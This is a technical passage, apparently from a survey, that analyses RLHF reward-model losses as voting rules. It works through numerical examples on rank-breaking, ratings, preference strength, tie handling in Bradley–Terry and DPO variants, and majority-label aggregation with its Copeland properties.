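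Suppose the true strengths of a, b and c are 4, 2 and 1. Annotators should then prefer a to c by odds of 4 to 1. If the developer keeps only best-against-worst pairs, the odds in the data are 8 to 1, because a and c are more likely to be at opposite ends of a ballot when a is on top. If the developer keeps only neighbouring pairs, the odds of a over b are 1.7 to 1 instead of 2 to 1. More data would not remove either error. The order a, b, c stays the same in both cases, so this kind of inconsistency affects the size of rewards before it affects the ranking.

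Pairing the item at one position with every item below it avoids the error because Plackett–Luce builds a ranking from the top down. Whenever a and b are both still available and the annotator picks one of them, the odds are 4 to 2 that it is a, regardless of what has already been picked.

If Plackett–Luce holds, every weighting that meets Zhao and Xia's condition eventually leads to the same scores. In the running example, Plackett–Luce does not hold, and the winner depends on the weighting. A wins if only the top position counts, but B wins once the comparison between second and third place has more than about 7% of the weight of each comparison with the top. A developer who picks weights for statistical reasons may be choosing between plurality and something close to Borda without realising it.

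Zhao and Xia prove that using all pairs at equal weight is the only consistent way to split complete rankings if the noise in annotators' judgements follows a bell curve, as in Louis Thurstone's older model. Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia (2014), in *Computing Parametric Ranking Models via Rank-Breaking*, give a general condition under which the same holds for other models. Equal weighting of all pairs is therefore a safe default when nobody knows the exact shape of the noise, provided that annotators share one scale.

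Real rankings often fail that condition. Azari Soufiani and colleagues tested their methods on 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, using the Plackett–Luce fit to the whole dataset as the correct answer. Splitting the rankings into all their pairs came closer to that answer than using only neighbouring pairs. However, the researchers noted that the model fits these data poorly, so their consistency results did not guarantee agreement.

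### Partial rankings

Annotators who face a long list may not order all of it. One might put a, b and d in an unordered top group, e in fourth place, and c and f below it. This ballot implies 11 comparisons, since a, b and d each beat e, c and f, and e beats c and f. Khetan and Oh (2016) explain in *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* that weighting all these comparisons equally generally gives inconsistent estimates.

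The difficulty is that the form of the ballot determines which pairs appear. Suppose responses a, b and c again have strengths of 4, 2 and 1, but annotators mark only the worst of the three. Then a and b are compared only when one of them is marked worst, and a seldom is. The odds of a over b become 2.7 to 1 instead of 2 to 1, and those of a over c become 5.8 to 1 instead of 4 to 1.

Khetan and Oh's repair begins by finding *separators*, which are responses whose exact position is known, with everything else clearly above or below. It keeps only the pairs between a separator and the responses below it. If the list has κ responses and the separator is in position p, each of these pairs gets a weight of

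1 / (κ − p).

In the ballot above, e is the only separator. The repair keeps e over c and e over f, each with a weight of ½, and discards the other nine comparisons.

In a simulation, annotators each saw 128 of 1,024 items and revealed which items held eight randomly chosen positions in their rankings. The repaired method's error fell in inverse proportion to the number of annotators. Equal weights on the same number of randomly chosen pairs produced inconsistent scores, although these could be more accurate in small samples because they varied less. Equal weights are consistent, however, for lists that order only the top few responses, and there the repair only improves precision.

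Discarding pairs can also make estimates less accurate. The exact loss for a partial ranking adds up the probabilities of all the complete rankings that fit it, and there can be far too many of these to compute. Khetan and Oh show that when annotators reveal only the response in position p, rank-breaking avoids a calculation that grows with (p − 1)!, but can increase the squared error by a factor of about p. Their follow-up, *Computational and Statistical Tradeoffs in Learning to Rank* (2016), therefore keeps some comparisons between whole groups of responses, which pairs cannot represent.

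The repair is harder to defend as a voting procedure. An annotator who marks only the worst response loses their vote, because nothing lies below that response and so the ballot provides no separator. The weights also change the rule for complete rankings. A response in position p wins κ − p pairs, each with a weight of 1/(κ − p), so its wins add up to one on every ballot where it isn't last. In the running example, the weighted totals are the same 90, 60 and 50 as under Plackett–Luce, and B's lead over A grows from 0.41 to 0.73. The method mostly rewards a response for avoiding last place, which may not be what developers want.

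### From ratings to pairs or to averages

Annotators can also rate each response separately, for example from 1 to 5. A developer can turn the ratings into pairs by treating the higher-rated response as the winner (ties need a separate rule). This keeps the order of each annotator's ratings but discards the distances between them.

Regression keeps the distances. It trains the reward model to minimise the squared error (r(a) − x)² over all the ratings x that response a received. Setting the slope to zero gives

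r(a) = average of the ratings of a,

so the response with the highest average rating wins. Social choice theorists call this rule score voting.

Suppose the 100 annotators give these ratings:

| Annotators | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| 9 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| 40 | 2 | 4 | 3 |

The average ratings are 3.71 for A, 2.97 for B and 1.90 for C, so A wins. If the first 41 annotators rated B at 4 instead of 2, B would win with 3.79. Nobody's ranking would change, so B wins under the all-pairs loss in both cases.

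If people rate each response on its own merits, then under score voting, unlike Borda, adding a response C cannot change the order of A and B, and adding a paraphrase of either one cannot help or hurt the other. Arrow's theorem does not rule this out because it applies to rules that use only rankings. The advantage disappears if people adjust their ratings to the alternatives shown, for instance by always giving the best response a 5.

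Ratings also give more influence to people who use more of the scale. An annotator who rates two responses at 1 and 5 moves the difference between the responses' average ratings four times as far as one who rates them at 3 and 4. The first 41 annotators above have an incentive to rate B at 2 even if they think it deserves a 4. And if different people rate different responses, a response's average can rise just because lenient annotators rated it. Pairs remove this last problem, since adding a point to all of one person's ratings does not change which response that person prefers.

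Converted ratings are also an imperfect substitute for direct comparisons. In *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions*, Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2020) developed a test for whether two sets of comparisons come from the same distribution, without assuming Bradley–Terry or any similar model. On real data, they found a statistically significant difference between comparisons people made directly and comparisons derived from numerical ratings. The test doesn't show whether either is closer to what people want. A developer who switches between the two kinds of data may therefore change the winner before choosing a loss.

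### Margins and strength weights

Some developers ask annotators to compare two responses and say how much better the winner is. Llama 2, a family of models that Meta released in 2023, used the answer as a margin m in the loss:

−log σ(r(winner) − r(loser) − m).

A stronger preference has a larger margin and so calls for a wider gap between the scores. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) compared this with a "scaled" Bradley–Terry loss, which multiplies the ordinary loss by the strength of the preference:

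−m · log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)).

Here the strength m might be 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". A comparison with a strength of 3 then has the same effect as three slight preferences. With only two responses, the one whose preferences have the greater total strength wins. This matches score voting if the strengths are proportional to the gaps between ratings.

Both losses give more influence to people with strong preferences, but to very different degrees. Suppose the 51 annotators who prefer A to B call it "much better", and every other preference in the running example is slight. The scaled loss puts A ahead of B by 0.64. A wins whenever these 51 preferences count more than 1.55 times as much as the others, so it would also have won if the 51 annotators had called it only "better".

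With margins of 3 and 1 in place of those weights, B still wins, by 0.29, because a margin has a limited effect on how hard each comparison pushes the scores apart. When A and B have equal scores, the push is σ(m), which is 0.95 for a margin of 3 and 0.73 for a margin of 1. A much stronger preference therefore counts for only 1.3 times as much, which makes margins closer to ordinary voting than they look. Since σ never exceeds 1, no margin on these 51 comparisons, however large, would make A win.

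Scaled losses also have limits, because a scale with few steps can show that some people care more than others but not that they care 50 times as much. In the earlier Pell Grant illustration, 20% of users gained 50 units from information about the grant and 80% lost one unit. On a three-step scale, the 20% could contribute at most 60 points of strength per 100 users, against 80 from the others, so the model would still learn to omit the grant.

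Annotators also gain influence by exaggerating. Someone who marks every preference as "much better" has three times the influence of someone who marks every preference as "slightly better". Scaling also gives more weight to pairs with strong preferences, which has the same effect as the unequal pair counts discussed earlier. If the 90 annotators who prefer B to C felt strongly about it, B would do better against A.

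The evidence for strength weights comes from benchmark accuracy. On RewardBench, which checks whether a reward model gives the better of two responses a higher score, *HelpSteer2-Preference* reports 92.7% for the scaled loss, well ahead of the ordinary and margin losses. Regression on helpfulness ratings reached 93.0%, so neither format had a clear advantage once the loss used preference strength. Training first on ratings and then on scaled comparisons reached 93.7%, which suggests that the two kinds of label contain somewhat different information. Because RewardBench designates one response in each pair as correct, its results can show that strength labels help a model recognise clear differences in quality, but not whose preferences should prevail when annotators disagree.

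NVIDIA's later dataset paper, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), kept the scaled loss for its conventional reward models, citing those earlier results. The researchers also used reinforcement learning to train generative reward models, which write a critique of a response before scoring it. They found that this worked only when they started from a model that already reasoned before answering. The voting rule for a generative reward model trained this way depends on how the reinforcement learning reward treats conflicting labels, and the Borda result for the standard loss does not automatically apply.

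## What happens when ties are dropped, split or modelled?

Annotators often see no difference between two responses, but the Bradley–Terry loss needs a winner for every comparison. Developers can drop the tied comparison, count it as half a win for each response, pick a winner at random, or switch to a model in which a tie is a possible outcome. The running example has no ties, so a separate electorate of 100 annotators is needed to show how this choice can decide the winner:

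| Annotators | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 44 | B first, A and C tied |
| 16 | A and C tied, B last |
| 6 | B, A, C |
| 12 | A, B, C |
| 12 | A, C, B |
| 10 | C, A, B |

A and B split the annotators 50–50, and B beats C by 62 to 38. Between A and C, 30 annotators prefer A, 10 prefer C and 60 are indifferent. The treatments give these results (the Davidson and Rao–Kupper models are explained below):

| Treatment of ties | A against B | A against C |
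|---|---|---|
| Half a win each | B leads by 0.03 | A leads by 0.43 |
| Random winner | Same on average | Same on average |
| Davidson model | B leads by 0.03 | A leads by 0.55 |
| Rao–Kupper model | B leads by 0.11 | A leads by 0.39 |
| Drop | A leads by 0.12 | A leads by 0.74 |

### Half a win or no vote

Half credit replaces the loss on a tied comparison of a with b by

−½ · log σ(r(a) − r(b)) − ½ · log σ(r(b) − r(a)).

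Every pair still counts as 100 comparisons, so the earlier proof applies and the loss ranks responses by a Borda count with shared points. On a ballot that puts B first and ties A with C, B gets two points, and A and C get half a point each. B totals 50 + 62 = 112 points, or 1.12 per annotator, and A totals 50 + 30 + 30 = 110 points, or 1.10 per annotator.

Dropping the ties leaves only 40 comparisons of A with C, so the condition for unequal counts applies instead. As before, hold A and B at the same score to see which finishes ahead. Together they win 92 of their 140 comparisons with C, so the best shared score predicts that each beats C 65.7% of the time. A's actual wins minus its predicted wins are then

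(50 − 50) + (30 − 0.657 · 40) = 3.7,

and the same difference for B is −3.7, so A wins.

Dropping ties here raises A's share of wins over C from 60% to 75% and reduces the weight of that pair. Reweighting the pairs equally, as Arena does, would undo only the change in weight, and A's lead over B would grow from 0.12 to 0.18.

Pareto optimality still holds if annotators submit complete ballots, because when everyone prefers one response to another, the preferred response has at least as many wins and no more losses against every third response.

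In a large dataset, picking a random winner for each tie has the same effect as giving each side half credit. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024) prove in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* that, with random winners, the Bradley–Terry loss fits the probability of a win plus half the probability of a tie. In a small dataset, the random picks add noise for no benefit. With these 100 ballots, A overtakes B if A wins at least 33 of the 60 coin tosses, which happens about one time in four.

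When instructions forbid ties, indifferent annotators have to pick a response, and they may not pick each one equally often. If 33 of the 60 indifferent annotators choose A for its length, their bias makes A the winner of the election.

Leaderboards generally use half credit. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) describes it as Chatbot Arena's rule. *SciArena* (2025), a platform for comparing models on questions about scientific literature, duplicates every vote and gives each side half of the tied votes. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026) enters each tie as one win for each side and each decisive vote twice. Without this duplication, a tie entered as two wins would have twice the weight of a decisive vote.

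### Giving ties a probability

Two extensions of Bradley–Terry from around 1970 allow a tie as a third outcome. P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper assumed that judges cannot perceive a difference smaller than some threshold α. Roger Davidson wanted the odds of a win against a loss to depend only on the two strengths, as in Bradley–Terry, and made the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities. Let d = r(a) − r(b). Davidson's model is

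P(a wins) = e^(d/2) / Z, P(b wins) = e^(−d/2) / Z, P(tie) = ν / Z,

where Z = e^(d/2) + e^(−d/2) + ν and the parameter ν controls how common ties are. The Rao–Kupper model is

P(a wins) = σ(d − α), P(b wins) = σ(−d − α),

P(tie) = (e^(2α) − 1) · σ(d − α) · σ(−d − α).

Both make ties more likely when the scores are close.

Suppose that in n comparisons a wins w times, loses l times and ties t times. The logarithm of the Davidson likelihood is

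(w − l) · d/2 + t · log ν − n · log Z.

Since w + l + t = n, the difference w − l equals 2(w + t/2) − n. For a given ν, the scores therefore depend only on the number of comparisons and on wins plus half the ties. At the best fit, each response's predicted wins plus half its predicted ties equal its actual wins plus half its actual ties. The predicted value for a pair increases with d and follows the same curve for every pair, so the Borda proof applies here too. If annotators compare all pairs equally often, Davidson's model ranks responses exactly as half credit does for any ν, although the gaps between scores differ in size.

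For Rao–Kupper, the part of the log-likelihood that depends on the scores is

(w + t) · log σ(d − α) + (l + t) · log σ(−d − α).

A tie in effect counts as a win for both responses. The 100 annotators comparing A with C therefore produce 160 results, 90 wins for A and 70 for C, while the other pairs have 100 results each. The extra results pull A's score towards C's, so B's lead grows.

This can produce a different winner from half credit. Suppose four of the ten annotators who rank C, A, B switch to A, C, B. Half credit and Davidson's model now elect A, by 114 to 112, but Rao–Kupper still elects B for any threshold. Because A and B are level head to head, its winner is the response with the higher ratio of (wins + ties) to (losses + ties) against C. That ratio is 94/66 = 1.42 for A and 62/38 = 1.63 for B.

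Adding tie parameters to improve the fit moves the voting rule from half credit towards dropping ties. Ameli and colleagues found that both classical models, with one tie parameter each, missed the tie outcomes on Chatbot Arena by more than 10%. Letting the tie parameter vary with the two language models being compared cut this error by two orders of magnitude. But if every pair has its own ν in Davidson's model, ν can match that pair's tie rate exactly, whatever the scores. The decisive votes alone then determine the scores, as if the developer had dropped the ties, and A wins the original example.

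Liu and colleagues object to half credit because it makes preferences look weaker than they are. If the Rao–Kupper model is correct and equally good responses tie half the time, a true gap of 1 shrinks to 0.77. They adjust the loss to correct for this, which makes sense if annotators are measuring a hidden strength. But if annotators are voting, the smaller gap accurately reflects that many of them had no preference.

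### Adding ties to DPO

In 2024, developers commonly discarded ties. Meta's Llama 3 team removed pairs with similar responses before DPO, and the Qwen2 team paired only the responses that a reward model scored highest and lowest. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tests whether discarding ties is necessary. It compares ordinary DPO with two versions that use the Rao–Kupper and Davidson probabilities, with parameters set so that equally good responses tie half the time.

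In the main translation experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model produced 32 English versions of each Chinese sentence, and an automatic metric, BLEURT, scored them against a human translation. The best and worst versions formed a pair with a clear winner, and the two different versions with the closest scores formed a tied pair. For summarisation, the researchers first ran DPO on the whole dataset and then treated the pair with the smallest reward gap for each prompt as a tie. Ordinary DPO has no label for ties, so when they trained it on tied pairs, they marked the slightly better response as the winner.

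| Training | Translation: best BLEURT score | Summarisation: best win rate against human summaries |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 67.1 | 71.5% |
| DPO, clear and tied pairs | 66.6 | 69.5% |
| Rao–Kupper version, clear and tied pairs | 67.1 | 68.0% |
| Davidson version, clear and tied pairs | 67.1 | 71.5% |

(The translation column leaves out a run of ordinary DPO that scored 67.7 by producing repetitive translations three times the proper length.)

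Adding ties to ordinary DPO slightly reduced its best performance and generally reduced the model's drift from its starting point. The tie-aware versions matched the best translation score with less than half the drift. In summarisation, the Rao–Kupper version had the lowest peak, but with only 256 test summaries, gaps of two or three points could be due to chance. At low drift, though, both tie-aware versions did better than ordinary DPO on clear pairs, winning about 67–68% of comparisons against about 64%.

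The effect on drift follows from DPO's exact solution. If a response wins a share p of its comparisons with another, the ideal policy multiplies its starting odds against that other response by (p/(1 − p))^(1/β). For a tie, p is one half, so a tied pair trains the model to keep the odds where they started.

These experiments are good evidence that ties need not harm training, but an automatic metric or a trained model, rather than indifferent people, decided which pairs were tied. Chen and colleagues noted that no substantial preference dataset with human-labelled ties existed at the time. Liu and colleagues' tie-aware reward model also outperformed Bradley–Terry, but again the ties were labelled by language models. *TODO* (2024) introduces another tie-aware version of DPO and also reports consistent gains over the original.

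### Who loses their voice?

Dropping ties removes a third of the comparisons made by the 60 indifferent annotators in the example, 44 of whom prefer B to A. Per-annotator averaging would compensate by weighting each of their remaining comparisons one and a half times as much as anyone else's, and B would win. Under either average, an annotator who considers all three responses equal drops out of the dataset. Half credit for ties keeps that annotator's comparisons, which narrow the gaps between scores without changing the order.

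Dropping ties matters most when nearly everyone is indifferent. Suppose that, of 100 annotators, 96 see no difference between two responses, three prefer the first and one prefers the second. Half credit gives the first response 51% of the vote and a lead of 0.04. Dropping the ties gives it 75% and a lead of 1.10. At β = 0.1, the fine-tuned model multiplies the odds of the first response by about 1.5 with half credit and by about 59,000 with ties dropped, so four annotators almost entirely determine which of the two responses it produces.

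Even when ties are modelled, the 96 tied votes may not affect the result. Chen and colleagues prove that if the votes follow Davidson's model, the ideal policy multiplies the starting odds by (P(a wins)/P(b wins))^(1/β). The share of ties does not appear in this formula, so with a ν that fits this pair, the policy again multiplies the odds by 59,000.

Removing tied pairs from the training data also does not keep a model neutral about such pairs. When Chen and colleagues tested their translation models on 3,980 new tied pairs, the model trained only on clear pairs strongly preferred one translation in most of them. At β = 0.1, its reward gaps had a standard deviation of 13.2, compared with 4.8 for ordinary DPO trained with ties and 1.3 for the Rao–Kupper version.

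Ties therefore contain information about which differences do not matter. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) add ties to the training data to stop models from relying on irrelevant features. In one task, the better of two hotels usually had certain irrelevant attributes in the training data but usually lacked them in the test data. The researchers made ties by pairing hotels that differed only in those attributes, and trained on each pair with a randomly chosen winner. With 500 ties chosen for their large reward gaps, the model picked the better hotel 92.1% of the time, against 74.6% with 500 ties chosen at random. The size of the gap, d, matters because the half-credit loss on a tie has a slope of ½ · tanh(d/2), which is zero when the model scores both responses equally.

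*Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) also constructs ties, but counts each one as a win for the response whose style usually loses, with a weight that cancels the average advantage of the style that usually wins. This can be reasonable for artificial ties, but if an annotator had reported the tie, it would record a preference the annotator did not express.

*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) uses the model's own reward gap to decide how far to treat each label as correct, reversed or a tie. On average, it won 60.5% of comparisons with ordinary DPO, while the next-best method won 55.5%. As a voting procedure it is troubling, because the model's current scores help decide whether a person's stated preference counts. Its tie loss, log(1 + e^|d|), is also much stronger than half credit. If a developer applied this loss to the 60 tied votes in the example, A and C would finish with exactly the same score,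 although 30 annotators prefer A and only 10 prefer C.

### Indifference, doubt or two bad answers?

The right way to treat ties depends partly on what annotators mean by them, which many labels do not record. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) includes a prompt in which AI judges give the same answer whether the two outputs are equally good or they cannot decide. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) interprets a tie as uncertainty or indifference. It ignores ties when measuring how strongly annotators agree but keeps them when estimating what annotators prefer. The annotation guide in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) has one label for equally good responses and another for pairs where both responses are bad or a judgment is impossible.

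Chatbot Arena's voters could choose "tie" or "both are bad" instead of picking a winner. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed about 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed. In 14 pairs that voters judged often in both years, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%, so voters had become harder to satisfy. Plain ties showed no such rise, and the stronger model's share of decisive votes stayed flat in 2024, so voters had not changed their minds about which model was better.

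Counting each "both are bad" vote as half a win for each model would make this rise in standards look like a narrowing gap between the models. If the stronger model wins 60% of decisive votes and there are no plain ties, its lead falls from 0.34 to 0.31. Dropping these votes avoids the problem but discards the voter's main point, that some third response should beat both. A loss based only on the gap between two scores cannot use that information.

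Plain ties are harder to interpret. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, studied three Arena datasets in which 30–40% of votes were draws. Draws were about 1.37 times as likely on the easiest questions and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones, but hardly more likely when the models' ratings were close. Four rating systems predicted results better, by a relative 0.5–3%, when they ignored draws. If a draw depends mainly on the question, it is weak evidence that two models are equally good, which supports dropping draws from a leaderboard. The argument is weaker for preference training, because a person who finds both answers to an easy question equally good has still expressed an opinion about those answers.

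Similar answers also produce ties. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) found that voters called a tie in 44% of contests between versions of the same model, compared with 35% for unrelated models. When voters did choose between two versions, their choices were more one-sided than Bradley–Terry scores predict. Votes between versions were an estimated 1.37 times as decisive as predicted when ties were dropped, and 1.19 times when ties were given half credit. Dropping ties therefore removes many of the comparisons between versions of the same model and exaggerates how strongly people distinguish between them.

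Half credit has a drawback too, because it gives the same result for 100 indifferent people as for 50 who strongly prefer A and 50 who strongly prefer B. In the example, A and B are level because the annotators disagree, not because anyone considers them equal. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined the two situations separately in MultiPref, where four annotators judged each pair and could declare a tie. When most annotators had declared a tie, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, a large Bradley–Terry reward model, still gave the response it scored higher an average win probability of 76%, not far below the 84% it gave when annotators agreed on a winner.

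## Should conflicting labels be settled by majority vote before training?

When several annotators label the same pair of responses and disagree, a developer can train on every label, or first replace them with a single label for the response most annotators preferred. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes majority labels as the standard approach. Using them changes the winner of the running example. The Bradley–Terry loss ranks B first with all 300 labels, but A first with only the three majority labels.

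### From majority labels to the Copeland rule

Xiao and colleagues derived the voting rule that majority labels produce. Let m(a,b) be 1 if more than half of the annotators prefer a to b, and 0 otherwise. The loss, summed over all ordered pairs, is

−Σ m(a,b) · log σ(r(a) − r(b)).

This is the ordinary loss with each share p(a,b) rounded to 0 or 1. The Borda proof needed the two shares for a pair to add up to one, and the rounded shares still do unless the vote is exactly tied. Setting the slope to zero therefore gives

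Σ_b σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ_b m(a,b).

The right-hand side is now the number of rivals that a beats by majority. By the same argument as before, one response scores higher than another exactly when it has more majority wins, which is the Copeland rule.

With K responses, a Condorcet winner beats each of the other K − 1 by majority, so no finite scores solve the equation. Adding the small penalty on squared scores that Siththaranjan and colleagues used for the Borda result also fixes this problem.

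In the running example, A has two majority wins, B has one and C has none. With a penalty of 0.005 times the square of each score, A scores 3.39 above B and B scores 3.39 above C, although A beat B by 51 votes to 49 and B beat C by 90 to 10. The model predicts that 97 annotators in 100 prefer A to B. At β = 0.1, fine-tuning would multiply the odds of A over B by about 500 trillion.

Under majority vote, a 51–49 split counts as much as a 99–1 split, so a few votes can have a large effect. If two annotators who prefer A to B switched to B, B would lead A by 3.39. With every label kept, the same two votes would only increase B's lead from 0.41 to 0.47.

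In return, majority labels satisfy several properties that the Borda count lacks. The table assumes that every annotator submits a complete ranking.

| Property | Every label (Borda) | Majority labels (Copeland) | Reason for the Copeland result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condorcet consistency | Fails | Holds | A Condorcet winner has K − 1 wins, and every rival has lost at least once |
| Majority | Fails | Holds | An option that more than half rank first is a Condorcet winner |
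| Pairwise majority consistency | Fails | Holds | If the majorities form a ranking, the options have K − 1, K − 2, …, 0 wins in that order |
| Pareto optimality | Holds | Holds | If everyone prefers a to b, then a beats b and every option that b beats |
| Clone independence | Fails | Fails | If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, all three tie. A paraphrase ranked just below B gives A and B two wins each and C only one |
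| Reinforcement | Holds | Fails | Merging votes can change which option has the majority, as shown below |

Xiao and colleagues prove the first four Copeland results for a reward model that can give each response any score. Ge and colleagues show that majority labels can violate Pareto optimality when rewards must instead be linear in fixed features.

### What happens when two groups merge?

A loss that adds up individual votes satisfies a version of reinforcement, the requirement that if two groups of voters reach the same result, the merged group must reach it too. If the same scores minimise both one team's loss L₁ and another team's loss L₂, they also minimise L₁ + L₂, the loss on the merged data, because no other scores can make either term smaller.

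This argument requires the two teams to agree on the whole reward function, not just the winner. Teams can agree on the winner, or even on the full order, while the gaps between their scores differ. In an earlier example, two teams that compared different pairs both returned A, B, C, but their gaps differed, so their pooled data put B first. When annotators compare every pair equally often, a winner shared by both teams also wins in the pooled data, because the pooled Borda totals are the sums of the teams' totals.

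With majority labels, two teams of annotators can produce identical reward functions separately but a different one when they are pooled before the vote. This happens if the first team has two annotators who rank B, A, C, two who rank A, C, B and one who ranks C, B, A, while the second has two who rank A, B, C, one who ranks B, C, A and two who rank C, A, B.

| | A against B | A against C | B against C |
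|---|---|---|---|
| First team | 2–3 | 4–1 | 2–3 |
| Second team | 4–1 | 2–3 | 3–2 |
| Merged | 6–4 | 6–4 | 5–5 |

Each team's majority preferences form a cycle, so each of the three responses has one win and they all get the same score. Merging the teams should also produce a three-way tie, but A beats both other responses and wins outright.

Adding the two teams' majority-label losses would have preserved the tie. The result changes because the developer takes the majority again after merging the votes. A developer who combines two published datasets of majority labels can therefore get a different winner from one who combines the original votes. This is a good reason to publish individual labels, since nobody can recover them from the majority.

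A small group with no overall favourite can also change the winner. Suppose nine annotators join the running example, three with each of the rankings B, A, C; A, C, B; and C, B, A. On their own they produce a three-way tie, but they turn A's 51–49 majority over B into a 55–54 majority for B, so the Copeland rule now elects B. Under Borda, they add nine wins to every response and leave the order unchanged.

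### Do majority labels remove noise?

Majority labeling violates reinforcement, which weakens the statistical case for it. A maximum likelihood estimator picks the result that makes the observed votes most probable. *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* (2025) cites a 2005 theorem by Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm that a rule that violates reinforcement cannot be such an estimator for any model in which votes are independent. A developer who treats annotators' votes as independent, noisy measurements of a correct answer therefore can't justify the Copeland rule as a maximum likelihood estimator.

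Settling labels by majority vote discards the strength of the evidence, as the Marquis de Condorcet's model of noisy voting shows. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) describes the model as assuming that there is one true ranking and that each voter picks the better option in each pair with the same probability p above one half, independently of everything else. The most probable ranking is then the one that agrees with the most individual comparisons. In the running example, A, B, C agrees with 201 of the 300 comparisons and B, A, C with 199. The first ranking is more probable by a factor of (p/(1 − p))², which is only 2.25 if p = 0.6. Despite this weak evidence, A over B gets the same majority label as it would if the vote were unanimous.

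If annotators erred at one constant rate, keeping every label would also recover the right order. At an error rate of 30%, a response that truly beats w of its K − 1 rivals has an expected Borda total of 0.7w + 0.3(K − 1 − w), which rises with w. Majority labels would widen the gaps between scores without improving the order. Developers have a better reason to use them if they are committed to majority rule and think that 51 people should prevail over 49 whatever either group thinks of C.

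### Does one label per pair give the same result?

Most preference datasets have only one label per pair. Xiao and colleagues argue that this helps to explain why RLHF works well despite failing so many voting properties. Their theorem has three premises:

- Annotators compare every pair of responses to a prompt.
- Exactly one annotator labels each pair, though different people may label different pairs.
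- The reward model can give each response to each prompt any score.

When every share is already 0 or 1, the ordinary loss is the same as the majority-label loss, so it satisfies Condorcet consistency and pairwise majority consistency.

If the only three labels are a over b, b over c and c over a, then a, b and c all get equal scores. This violates Pareto optimality as Xiao and colleagues define it for this setting, because a must score higher than b when all the available labels on that pair favour a, even if there is only one. They call the consistency of ordinary RLHF "largely incidental", because it results from the cost of hiring several annotators per pair.

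The theorem's main weakness is that it concerns only majorities of the recorded labels. Suppose a developer collects labels for the running example from randomly chosen annotators, with different people for each pair, and takes the majority label when a pair has several.

| Labels per pair | A first | B first | C first | Three-way tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 44% | 4% | 21% |
| 3 | 33% | 47% | 1% | 19% |
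| 101 | 57% | 42% | 0% | 1% |

The theorem holds for every dataset in the first row, because the loss ranks a response first whenever it wins all its recorded comparisons. But that response is A, the population's Condorcet winner, in only 31% of datasets. Using three labels per pair barely helps, and A becomes more likely than B to rank first only with 27 or more labels per pair.

The same five researchers prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) that RLHF is not Condorcet-consistent as a function of human preferences. This is compatible with the other theorem, which takes as its input the recorded labels rather than the preferences behind them. Halpern and colleagues likewise state the Borda result for the population's true shares, and An and colleagues limit their claims about voting rules to the population. For a developer who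 wants to know what people prefer, the population's majorities matter more than majorities among the recorded labels, which depend on who happened to label each pair.

The third premise is also unrealistic, because a reward model uses the same parameters for every prompt. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* shows that when a model scores responses through a learned representation, minimizing the loss replaces the preference on each pair with the average over all pairs that the representation does not distinguish, then fits scores to those averages as closely as the model allows.

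Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 prompts that the reward model treats alike, each with its own version of A, B and C, and one randomly chosen annotator labels each pair. Each prompt on its own satisfies the first two premises. But the pooled labels split about 510–490 for A over B, 600–400 for A over C and 900–100 for B over C. Minimizing the loss on these labels therefore ranks B first, with a reward about 0.41 higher than A's, as with complete ballots.

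Taking the majority of three labels for each pair would increase B's lead to 0.46, because the share of labels for B over C would rise from 90% to 97%, while the share for A over B would rise only from 51% to 51.5%. A would finish first only if each majority came from about 40 labels or more. Datasets with three to five annotators per pair have far fewer, so a developer who wants the Copeland winner may not get it from majority labels.

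A result from a different kind of training suggests that the labels on some prompts can strongly affect what a model learns about others. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) studied reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, with rewards based on the majority answer instead of the correct one. In one model's first training batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 prompts. To a first approximation, the batch update still raised the expected correct reward on 82% of them, because the other prompts contributed about ten times as much as the prompt's own wrong label. Preference labels on matters of taste may not generalise in the same way, but a prompt's own label need not determine what the model learns about that prompt.

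### How reward models score contested pairs

With two responses and enough labels, training on every label should make the model's predicted probability for a response match the share of annotators who preferred it, so a closely contested pair should come out near 50%. Replacing the labels with the majority choice before training should push the prediction for the winning response towards 100%, however close the vote was.

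Zhang and colleagues trained reward models based on Llama 3 8B both ways, on MultiPref and on HelpSteer2, which has three to five annotators per pair. The table shows the average probability each model gave to the response it scored higher, on pairs outside the training data.

| Test pairs | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all labels |
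|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators agreed on a winner | 79% | 67% | 75% | 72% |
| Most annotators called a tie | 66% | 58% | 67% | 63% |
| Annotators disagreed | 80% | 66% | 72% | 68% |
| Annotators strongly preferred opposite responses | 82% | 69% | 73% | 69% |

Keeping all labels made the models less confident, as the theory predicts, but on agreed and contested pairs alike. On MultiPref, the model trained on all labels was about as confident when annotators disagreed (66%) as when they agreed (67%). When Zhang and colleagues used the gap between scores to pick out contested pairs, both kinds of model did slightly worse than chance.

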